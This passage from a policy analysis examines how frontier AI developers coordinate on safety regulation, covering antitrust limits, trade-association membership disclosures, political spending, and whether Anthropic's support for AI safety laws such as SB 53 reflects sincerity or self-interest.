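Frontier developers would find it harder to agree on stricter legislation. Amodei's outline includes legal limits on the pace of development, whereas OpenAI has been flexible about which bill passes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters in September that the company would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "Whatever we can get through", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He favoured a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and was open to a Senate proposal involving Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. OpenAI would therefore be a useful partner in passing a modest bill, but it might not hold out for a strong one.

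The way a coalition makes decisions can let its least willing member determine how strict its rules are. Suppose developers A, B and C would accept rules of strictness up to 8, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the coalition can adopt only what every member accepts, its rules can be no stricter than 3.

| Members | Strictest rule they could all accept | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | One |
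| A and B | 6 | Two |
| A, B and C | 3 | Three |

Adding C to the coalition halves its standard. It may not make C any safer, because C was already willing to accept a standard of 3 on its own. But auditors could then check whether C kept to that standard, and C could no longer quietly relax its rules when competition increased. If a disaster at any one developer would harm everyone, the most valuable change is to raise C's standard above 3. A voluntary coalition is poorly suited to doing that, whereas a law could do it without C's consent.

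Developers A and B can still do more than the standard requires. But legislators may treat a joint standard as the most that the industry can manage, as OpenAI encouraged Massachusetts to do with the Illinois law. Developer A would then have to tell them that its own coalition's standard was too weak. In a group of three instead of 80, its partners could not easily dismiss it as an outlier, but a quarrel might end the coalition.

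### What antitrust law permits

Competitors that act together risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a joint technical standard, but they treat agreements to fix prices or limit output much more harshly. A promise by three rivals to delay their best models could look like a limit on output, even if they made it for safety.

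Companies may, however, jointly petition the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. This is the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965. In the first case, railways had campaigned for laws against lorry companies. In the second, large coal companies and a union had lobbied for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

Broad associations rely on the same protection. In May 2026, about fifty of them, including CCIA, CTA, NetChoice and SIIA, asked the antitrust agencies to state this protection clearly in new guidelines. Their letter, ICI's *Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), cites a court ruling that the First Amendment protects joint lobbying even when competitors seek "government action that would eliminate competition". It also argues that belonging to the same association is not evidence of a conspiracy. The signatories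 have an interest in this reading, but the protection for joint lobbying is well established.

The protection does not always cover efforts to influence a private standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code, and won the vote 394 to 390. Many governments routinely adopted that code into law, but the Supreme Court held that the association was still a private body, so the doctrine did not protect the manufacturers. If the Standards Authority wrote a rule that shut out open models, its founders could not escape a lawsuit merely by arguing that legislators might adopt the rule later.

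A good motive does not make an agreement among competitors lawful either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted a change in the law, but their boycott was still an agreement among competitors. Frontier developers that jointly withheld new models until Congress acted might face the same objection.

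| Joint action by frontier developers | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Sending Congress a letter in favour of a safety bill | Protected, even if the bill would hurt competitors |
| Warning one another about security threats | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Writing a common testing standard | Courts would weigh benefits against harm to competition |
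| Agreeing to delay models or limit their capabilities | Risky without a law or an exemption |

Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared the talks to cooperation among airlines. Amodei, however, wrote that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both can be right, since they may have had different actions in mind. A joint testing standard carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down.

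Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could indeed let the leading companies divide the market while talking about safety. A narrower one, such as Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed, is less open to that criticism. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. As described, it would protect warnings among competitors but not an agreement on how fast to build.

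OpenAI's proposed limits would go further because they restrict the product itself. Each developer may lawfully adopt such a limit alone. If several adopt it by agreement, they would face much less antitrust risk under a statute that required it of everyone, and they may lobby for that statute together. Antitrust law protects this joint lobbying most clearly, but neither the Forum nor the planned Authority has taken it on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could already send Congress a joint letter on a specific bill without an antitrust exemption, so the obstacle is their disagreement about what the letter should ask for.

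## Disclosing disagreements with an association

Frontier developers that cannot agree on a joint letter can each publish a membership review, which lists the associations the company pays, compares their positions on particular policies with its own, and reports what the company did about each conflict. A review goes further than endorsing a bill because it names the association on the other side, which Anthropic did not do when it endorsed SB 53. It also makes dissent easier to attribute, since outsiders no longer have to guess which members wanted a letter.

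### How the practice grew in climate policy

Campaigners and investors developed these reviews for companies whose associations fought climate laws. Shortly before the 2015 Paris climate summit, Metzger and Moss urged companies to find out what their associations were telling governments. In *Who Is Speaking on Climate Policy for Your Company?*, written for the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, they noted that a large company can belong to hundreds of associations, with different employees representing it in each, so it may contradict itself by accident. They thought other companies did so deliberately, to look supportive of climate action while delaying it.

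A review can catch accidental contradictions, but a company that contradicts itself on purpose already knows about the conflict and will probably disclose it only under pressure. On climate lobbying, much of that pressure came from investors. Ramani's *Blueprint for Responsible Policy Engagement on Climate Change* reports that in 2019, 200 institutions managing $6.5 trillion wrote to 47 large American companies, asking them to disclose their associations' climate lobbying and act on any mismatch. In 2020, a resolution asking Chevron to report on whether its lobbying fitted the Paris Agreement won 53% of the vote.

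*Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022), from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics (LSE), recommends that companies publish a yearly "political impact statement". The company would describe its own lobbying and that of its associations, assess how both had affected climate policy, explain any conflict with its public position, and say who inside the company oversees this work. BNP Paribas Asset Management, which had filed the Chevron resolution, helped fund the guidance, so it partly reflects what investors wanted to know. Investors also backed a Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which LSE dates to March 2022.

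Microsoft's *Sustainability Policy Alignment* (2024) is a useful model because it covers ITI. Microsoft compared its positions on eleven climate policies with those of eight organisations, marking each organisation as in favour, opposed, mixed or without a position. Short notes explain the harder cases. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, opposed the Inflation Reduction Act although it liked its climate provisions. ITI endorsed the goals of two proposed rules on reporting emissions, then asked for changes to make compliance easier.

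AI bills need the same kind of note, because an association can oppose a large bill while accepting its section on frontier models. If the association's position is "oppose unless amended", the note could list the amendments it wants.

Microsoft's review compares positions much better than it explains what the company did about them. Where it found a conflict, Microsoft promised to "redouble efforts" to bring the association closer to its own view, but it gave no deadline.

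### What American law already reveals

Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress above certain spending thresholds to register and file quarterly reports. They must name their lobbyists, the issues they lobbied on and the parts of government they contacted, and estimate the money involved. They do not have to disclose whether the client supported or opposed a bill.

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows how little lobbying forms can reveal. The firm registered to lobby for Anthropic from 17 December 2025 on "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence". The form also discloses that one of the firm's four lobbyists had been chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, but its description of the work would equally fit a firm hired to defeat safety bills.

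The spending totals may also be incomplete. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) accused Google of using an obscure legal strategy to keep its executives' lobbying out of its federal disclosures.

Registrants must also disclose affiliated organisations on the registration form, meaning any organisation other than the client that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and takes part in it or controls it. When an association registers, this can include its members. Many large members would exceed the $5,000 threshold, but a member that pays its dues and leaves the planning to others does not have to be listed. An association can usually list its members on its website instead of on the form. The requirement does not cover the associations a client belongs to, so Anthropic's registration would not show its memberships.

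Tax law produces a more useful number, the share of dues that an association spends on lobbying. A company cannot deduct that share from its taxable income, just as it cannot deduct its own lobbying costs, so the association must estimate the share and tell its members, or pay a tax itself. The notice goes only to members, but some of them publish the figures. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists the dues and the lobbying share for each association. Microsoft reports its payments in broad bands, and Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* gives only names.

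| Company | What it publishes about its payments to ITI |
|---|---|
| Accenture | $250,000 in dues, of which $43,750 went on lobbying |
| Microsoft | Between $100,000 and $499,000, of which $81,375 was not deductible |
| Google | That ITI is among the groups it pays |

One company's candour can expose another's figures. Accenture's lobbying share was 17.5% of its dues. If ITI gave Microsoft the same percentage, then Microsoft paid:

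*$81,375 ÷ 0.175 = $465,000*

This figure falls inside Microsoft's band and is round, which suggests that the assumption is right. A developer that keeps its dues secret may therefore be concealing less than it thinks.

The tax figure does not separate lobbying on AI from lobbying on tax or visas, and it generally leaves out lawsuits, which NetChoice and CCIA file often. Federal lobbying reports don't cover state bills, although California has its own reporting system. For SB 53, the best public record was the Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents.

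### What the developers publish

Microsoft discloses the most about its memberships. In a policy restated in August 2025, it promises to review them every year, publish a list and ask each association that receives at least $25,000 how much of the money went on lobbying. The lists go back to 2011 but cover only one department's payments. The list for the year to June 2024 has 20 names, and BSA is not one of them. BSA's accounts suggest that Microsoft paid it well over $1 million the following year, more than it reported paying any association on the list. The money may come from another department's budget. The lists are also late, and in June 2026 the newest one on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page was still the 2024 list.

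Google's list for 2025 is much longer. It covers the groups that receive the most from its American policy team, including charities. Seven of the nine associations that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended are on it: TechNet, CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. Google took no recorded position on the bill, but it was helping to fund most of the organised business opposition to it. This does not prove that Google wanted the bill defeated, since a company this size belongs to a great many associations. If the list had included a column for Google's own position, readers could have seen whether it agreed with them.

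A company's membership list can include groups on opposite sides of an issue. Google's list includes both ITI, which later tried to remove the chip bills from the defence bill, and American Compass, the think tank that backed two of them. Google says on its *Transparency* page, last updated in February 2026, that funding a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda. In its *2023 Environmental Report*, the company said that it assessed whether its participation in associations fitted the Paris Agreement. InfluenceMap complained in its LobbyMap database that Google's membership list omits the associations' climate positions.

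Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to assess. Most of the evidence about their memberships comes from associations' announcements, testimony and news reports, and it is unclear whether either company publishes a full list. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, covers how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments on safety and security, and a table of its association memberships would fit there easily.

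Anthropic announces some of its political spending, but not always the conditions attached. The company publicised its donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and many people assumed the money could help candidates. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had barred its use in federal elections, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. A membership review could mislead in the same way if it named an association but not the conditions on the company's money.

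### What Anthropic told investors

A securities filing is a stricter kind of disclosure, because a company can face lawsuits over false or misleading statements in it. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The company still expected to continue backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

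The passages Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* describe this activity as contributions, advocacy and support for political organisations. They do not mention dues to trade associations or disagreements with them. Investors would have little reason to ask about dues, since a few hundred thousand dollars for TechNet would make no difference to them. The share numbers and prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) imply that the company hoped to raise roughly $60 billion in November.

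In the filing, Anthropic told investors that the regulation it advocates would also apply to Anthropic and could slow its growth relative to competitors. This admission helps Anthropic's case, but it is a general statement, and companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

Shareholders are also less likely to force a review on Anthropic than on an oil company. The Anthropic founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a resolution like Chevron's could not win a majority without its support. A proposal supported by 34% of the other votes would get about 17% of the total. Pressure would have to come from employees, customers or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors.

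### A sample entry for TechNet and SB 53

An entry in a membership review can be short. The one below uses the public facts about Anthropic and TechNet, and marks the gaps.

| Field | Entry | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Joined at the end of 2022 or later; probably still a member in September 2025 | Partly |
| TechNet's position | Oppose unless amended; wanted narrower disclosure and at least 60 days to correct a breach | Yes |
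| Anthropic's position | Support, from 8 September 2025 | Yes |
| Dues, and the share spent on lobbying | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Steps taken inside TechNet | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Result | TechNet still wanted amendments; the bill became law on 29 September 2025 | Yes, but not whether Anthropic softened TechNet's position |
| Condition for leaving | Unknown | Apparently not |

Outsiders can assemble the two positions from public documents, but only Anthropic or TechNet can fill most of the gaps. The share of Anthropic's dues that went to lobbying should be easy to disclose, because TechNet has to tell Anthropic that share unless TechNet pays the lobbying tax itself.

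Disclosing steps taken inside an association is more delicate, because committee members expect privacy. Anthropic could describe its own request without quoting anyone else. For example, it could write that it asked TechNet's staff in July to take no position and that they declined. TechNet could dispute this if it were false, so the entry would be better evidence than a claim to have argued "behind the scenes".

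A dated entry would also protect Anthropic from careless summaries. Lansing wrote that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, and linked to a report on its July 2024 letter asking for changes. By late August, Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. An entry with both dates would show readers that the position had changed, and they could still criticise the change or the hesitant wording.

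### What companies did after disclosing

The best-known evidence on the effects of disclosing disagreements is discouraging. Hiar and Cama (2024), in *Climate strife divides US Chamber. Will departures follow?*, examined filings and statements from more than 50 large companies with ties to the US Chamber of Commerce. At least 37 members had reported some disagreement with the Chamber's climate lobbying. Ten of them sat on its 84-member board, and two of those, Shell and Ford, also sat on its executive committee. Meta had written that it publicly opposed the Chamber's position. Pfizer reported that it had tried and failed to influence the Chamber.

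Yet no company had left the Chamber over climate policy for more than a decade. The 37 companies are not a representative sample of the roughly 300,000 members the Chamber claims, because the reporters chose large companies, many of them under investor pressure. But they do show that companies can disagree at the highest level of an association and remain members for years.

In January 2024 Microsoft reported that it supported a federal rule on climate disclosure and promised to work harder on associations that disagreed. In March the Chamber sued to block the rule. Microsoft paid the Chamber between $500,000 and $999,999 that financial year, of which $283,500 went to lobbying and other costs that Microsoft could not deduct. LobbyMap later found that Microsoft was still a member and that a Microsoft executive sat on the Chamber's board.

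Oil companies have been more willing to leave smaller groups. ExxonMobil judged in 2021 that the Independent Petroleum Association of America was "misaligned" with its climate policy, and left the following year. Equinor had left the same association in 2020. Shell, TotalEnergies and BP left an association of fuel makers in 2019 and 2020. Shell said it leaves when it consistently finds serious conflicts, but sometimes stays when it expects to do more good as a member.

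The reviews' contribution to these departures is hard to measure because investors were demanding both reviews and changes in lobbying. Sullivan and colleagues credit the reviews with leading some energy companies to withdraw. But Shell and BP left the fuel makers' association and stayed in the Chamber, which suggests that reviews mainly lead companies to leave associations they valued little. TechNet and ITI are more like the Chamber than like a specialist oil association, because they work on many issues that matter to their members.

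A company can also cut its funding without leaving. Walmart disclosed that it fully supports only groups whose priorities match its own. The Chamber is not one of them, so Walmart funds only particular Chamber programmes, such as those on legal reform and the workforce. Tracey Rembert, who works on shareholder campaigns at the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, thought this was easier than resigning. Funding selected programmes weakens the usual excuse that a member must pay for everything an association does. The benefit is partly symbolic, though, because the association can still shift other members' money into the lobbying that Walmart avoids.

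Disclosure may have mattered more where companies followed it with their own public lobbying. Sustainable Views reported that Salesforce, Microsoft and Google openly backed California's climate-disclosure bill while the state's chamber of commerce opposed it, and quoted a campaigner who believed their support had saved the bill. Legislators could see the companies' disagreement with the chamber before voting, whereas a review published the following January would have come too late.

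### Whether disclosure becomes a substitute for leaving

Critics fear that a company will publish its disagreement and then feel free to keep paying the association. Trellis described Microsoft's membership of the Chamber as a "dead weight" on an otherwise good climate record. Rembert considered a reported conflict a warning sign, and a bigger one if the company did not say what it would do next. Reviews could even help an insincere company distance itself from lobbying that it is quietly glad to fund.

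Publishing a review of its disagreements with an association could inform the public but make even a sincere developer less likely to act on them. Suppose, using invented figures, that membership is worth $3 million a year to a developer and that criticism for staying costs it $4 million, so it should leave. If the review satisfies half the critics, the cost falls to $2 million and the developer should stay.

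A developer can reverse this by publishing a condition for leaving, which ties its hands in Fearon's sense. If the association meets the condition and the developer stays anyway, critics can accuse the developer of breaking its word. Suppose the lost trust costs another $2 million. Staying then costs $4 million again, so the developer should leave.

Microsoft says it will not support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its interests and policy agenda. TechNet works on hundreds of state bills a year, so opposing a single safety law would be a very small part of its work. Under that wording, Anthropic would never have to leave TechNet over a law like SB 53, however much it cared about the law.

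Google forbids associations from using its money for "political expenditures", repeats the ban in a letter with every payment, and reserves the right to stop all payments if an association breaks it. The ban evidently does not cover ordinary lobbying, which is what most of these associations do, but it shows that a large member can attach a specific condition to its dues and keep its memberships.

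A stronger condition for Anthropic might read: "We will leave TechNet if it asks Congress to override SB 53 without creating an equivalent federal duty and does not withdraw the request within 30 days." Anyone could check whether TechNet had made the request, and the condition would have a real chance of being met because TechNet already supports federal preemption. A promise to leave if TechNet denied that AI carried any risks would be just as clear but almost worthless, since TechNet is unlikely ever to do so.

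Anthropic could still rewrite the condition when it became inconvenient, as it did with parts of its safety policy in 2026. It could make this harder by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether TechNet had met the condition, and by promising to publish the decision. Anthropic would still control the wording, but it could no longer excuse itself from the condition without others noticing.

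When a developer publishes its threshold, the association also learns how far it can go. TechNet might stop just short of the line, for example by supporting preemption in general without mentioning SB 53. This would still help a developer that wanted to protect the law, because TechNet would be lobbying against it less directly. Anthropic's resignation from ITI had no such effect because it came after the letter on the chip bills. If Anthropic had published a condition a month earlier, ITI would have had a reason to reconsider before sending the letter.

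Companies that disclose more can also face more scrutiny. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinising it more closely than less transparent competitors. Membership reviews expose companies to the same unfairness. Hiar and Cama could count the 37 companies only because those companies had reported their disagreements. Members that fully agreed with the Chamber's climate lobbying, or kept their objections private, were left off the list. If Anthropic alone published a review, reporters would ask why it still paid TechNet and might never ask Google the same question.

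## The objection that the dissent is self-interested

A developer could disclose every disagreement with its associations, and even leave them, because it expected to profit from the rules they oppose. Critics make this argument about Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. Support for a rule shows sincerity only if the rule costs the supporter something.
2. The rules Anthropic supports mostly require what it already does, or cost its rivals more.
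3. Anthropic therefore gives up little by supporting them, and may gain.
4. So its support for those rules, and its dissent from associations that oppose them, is weak evidence that it fears catastrophe.

If a sincere company and a cynical one would both have endorsed a bill, the endorsement should not change an observer's opinion of the company.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. Sacks, who made his career investing in technology companies, has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily,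 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

To show that Anthropic has a capture strategy, a critic needs evidence, beyond the four steps, of conduct that a cynical company would choose and a sincere one would avoid. Some critics don't claim that Anthropic has such a strategy. Karpf was willing to suppose that Dario Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objected to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast the industry should move.

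### How a firm can gain from a rule it must obey

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule costs competitors more, they have to charge more or sell less, which lets the favoured firm raise its own price. It gains when the price rises by more than its own cost per unit, provided it doesn't lose too many sales.

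Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm sells 100 million units at $10 each and spends $6 on each, for a profit of $400 million. A new rule adds $1 to its unit cost and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises to $12. Even if the firm now sells only 90 million units, it earns:

*90 million × ($12 − $7) = $450 million*

In 1968, Oliver Williamson described a real case, the coal wage agreement behind the Pennington lawsuit. Large mechanised mines could afford the agreed wages because they needed fewer workers per ton.

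The political scientist Amanda Kennard applied the idea to climate policy in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), arguing that a firm may support costly regulation if it would cost its competitors more. If so, a company's support for a carbon rule is poor evidence that it cares about the climate. Her argument fits Volkswagen, which lobbied for strict carbon targets once it had electric cars to sell.

Tobacco is a harsher precedent. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its main rivals opposed the law and complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. Few people concluded that Philip Morris had begun to put health before sales. But public-health groups also wanted the law, so self-interested support from a company does not show that a law is bad.

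The theory fits some costs better than others. A wage or a carbon price adds to the cost of every unit, so it directly raises rivals' prices. Safety plans, audits and incident reports are mostly fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a developer sells. They would help Anthropic mainly by driving a competitor out of the market or discouraging a new one from entering, so the objection depends heavily on which companies a rule exempts.

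### Whether sincere support has to hurt

In the signalling model, support for a law shows sincerity if an insincere developer would lose by offering it. A sincere developer may even come out ahead, because it wants the law, so it is slightly wrong to claim that support shows sincerity only if it hurts the developer. The objection therefore has to show that an insincere Anthropic would have supported the same rules, which is harder than showing that the real Anthropic was not harmed by supporting them.

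Supporting regulation also burdens a developer in ways beyond compliance. Amodei described some of these burdens in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which appears in full Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that an investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose California's SB 1047 outright, and that parts of the government had been hostile to the company partly because it was willing to fight for regulation. He did not name the investor, so nobody can check that story. The hostility is better documented, since reporters heard White House officials complain about Anthropic's lobbying in 2025.

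His account of SB 1047 also bears on the theory of rivals' costs. Amodei wrote that he spent several hours a day for some weeks on the bill, asking other companies what worried them and drafting alternative versions. He hoped amendments would persuade at least one large developer to become neutral, because he expected a veto otherwise. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to work this hard to make a bill acceptable to them. The effort failed, and the evidence that he made it is mostly his own word, but the other companies could contradict him if his account were false.

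He had read public-choice economics, the field that studies capture, to see whether the charge was fair. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the critics' application of it to AI makes almost no sense. An accused party was likely to conclude that anyway, so the exemptions are better evidence than his conclusion.

### Who would have to comply

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic supported SB 53's exemption for companies below a revenue threshold and had proposed an early version of it. A company that wanted to use the law to keep start-ups out of its market would have opposed the exemption.

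Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That argument applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic could profit from the failure of a start-up that trains a competing model. The exemption is a better answer to the charge because it protects both kinds of start-up.

Large rivals such as OpenAI and Google gain nothing from the exemption. But if, as Anthropic wrote, they already followed similar practices, SB 53 would have cost them about as little as it cost Anthropic. That would make the law a poor way to raise competitors' costs.

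The company's later proposals would reach further. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory outside testing of every model above a computing-power threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A threshold based on computing power, unlike one based on revenue, can apply to a small company with a very large model.

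Such tests are hardest for developers of open-weight models to pass, because these developers can't repair a weak safeguard after release and users can try to strip the safeguards out. EconoTimes reported that some social-media users suspected Anthropic's strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage. Their suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic sells closed models and loses business to cheap open ones. But a developer sincerely concerned about safety would probably propose the same test, since it should worry about dangerous models that nobody can recall.

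| Anthropic's position | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to rivals | Would raising rivals' costs explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 | Small | Small for large developers, almost none for small ones | Poorly |
| Support for outside evaluations every four months in Massachusetts | New and recurring | Similar for other large developers | Poorly |
| Opposition to a liability shield in Illinois | Loss of legal protection | The same loss | Poorly, unless Anthropic thought rivals more likely to need it |
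| Support for chip controls | Little direct cost | Heavy for chip sellers and Chinese developers | Well |
| Support for testing before release | Delay, and possibly a blocked model | Similar for closed models, heavier for open ones | Partly |

Commercial advantage could explain Anthropic's position on chip controls almost by itself, but it explains much less of its position on the state bills. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and that it was giving up significant revenue to do so. He gave no figure, and the policy is better evidence of his views on China than of his views on safety law.

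His newest proposals are harder to classify as self-interested or not. In November 2026 he proposed a waiting period to slow the cycle in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and powers to hold back releases on safety grounds. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If everyone must wait three months before each new generation, the leader stays six months ahead. If a law instead caps capability for a year, the rival reaches the cap after six months and catches up. A cynical leader would therefore welcome the waiting period and resist the cap, so the details of any bill to slow development will be better evidence of self-interest than the principle of slowing down.

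### Whether a rule that matches present practice binds later

When a law requires companies to publish safety plans, a company that already does so loses the freedom to stop. That freedom is worth most when competition is fierce or new managers take over. How much the company loses depends on the penalty for breaking the law.

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that dropping a safety practice would save a developer $100 million. A law that prevented the developer from dropping it would cost an average of $10 million a year. But if the developer could drop the practice and pay a single fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum, the law would cost an average of $100,000 a year. Repeated violations and bad publicity would raise that cost, but a determined company could still treat the law as a modest expense.

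SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its own safety framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic loosened its safety policy soon after the law took effect in January 2026. The law is useful because it prevents a company from abandoning its promises quietly, but the company can still replace them with weaker ones.

So the critics are largely right about SB 53 taken alone, but Amodei argues that it shouldn't be judged that way. In his December post he wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and that the sponsor had to compromise to get at least one other large developer to be neutral. He added that, with SB 53 passed, Anthropic could promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If Anthropic published its earlier draft with a date on it, outsiders could see how much more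 it had been willing to accept.

The history of New York's RAISE Act supports the critics. In his June essay, Amodei listed it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. A year earlier, when the legislature had just approved a stricter version, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained publicly that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. The governor later signed a version much closer to California's. Clark's complaints may have been fair, but Anthropic's support grew as the bill moved closer to the company's existing practice, as the objection predicts.

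In Massachusetts, by contrast, Anthropic supported a new duty that Google and OpenAI opposed. The claim that Anthropic supports only rules that require what it already does was more accurate in 2025 than by the autumn of 2026.

### Mixed motives

Self-interest and sincere belief can lead to support for the same policy. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic illustration in a 1983 essay on Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Legislators who passed it pleased both groups.

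One company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, supporting a rule on principle and profiting from it, and Anthropic's business plan more or less requires it to be both. In his September essay, Amodei said the aim was to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that companies compete on. If customers and regulators reward careful developers, then rules that favour careful developers help Anthropic, whether or not its leaders are sincerely worried about dangers such as pandemics.

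An observer learns little about motive from such rules, and should pay more attention to cases in which profit and safety conflict. In one such case, the Illinois liability shield, Anthropic chose the side that exposed it to lawsuits. It did much worse in another, which involved a federal bill that it wrote itself.

### What the money can signal

Anthropic has spent heavily on politics. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a non-profit run jointly by Republican and Democratic strategists (Anthropic, 2026). The group campaigns for transparency rules, controls on chip exports and regulation of AI's biological and cyber risks. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic later gave the group another $20 million. *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1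 million of his own money to a political committee that favours AI regulation.

When it announced the first gift, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit and argued that good governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers. A self-interested company could easily say the same things, but the group Anthropic funded has taken a specific position on preemption, one that directly opposes what TechNet and ITI want from Congress.

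Leading the Future, a network of political groups on the other side, wants a light national framework and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By its own count, it raised $125 million that year, about three times Anthropic's two donations combined.

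Anthropic has also increased its federal lobbying, spending more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
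| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These totals are poor evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, but also on Defense Department procurement, an Energy Department science programme and AI in health care. In June the company had to negotiate over the export controls on its own models. Some of the spending therefore protected the company's own business, and outsiders can't tell how much.

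The donations are easier to interpret because Public First Action has a clear purpose, but they are small for Anthropic. In October 2025 its annualized revenue was $7 billion, so each gift was worth about one day's sales, and the company has grown a great deal since. A cynical company could have afforded to spend $40 million on its reputation, and a cynical executive with Amodei's shares could have afforded his $1 million for the same reason.

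The donations can show that Anthropic is willing to make enemies. By funding the other side, it set itself against one of Silicon Valley's most powerful investors and the president of its main competitor, while the White House was friendly to both. An insincere developer would have been safer giving to nobody. But Anthropic barred the use of its donations in federal elections, which makes them less threatening to politicians who oppose regulation and less likely to bring about a law that an insincere donor would fear.

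### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

A company's private requests can reveal more than its public ones, because there is no general audience to impress. The draft federal bill that Politico published in October 2026 was a complete text that Anthropic itself wrote on the subject it claims to care about most.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc reported that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay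 the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

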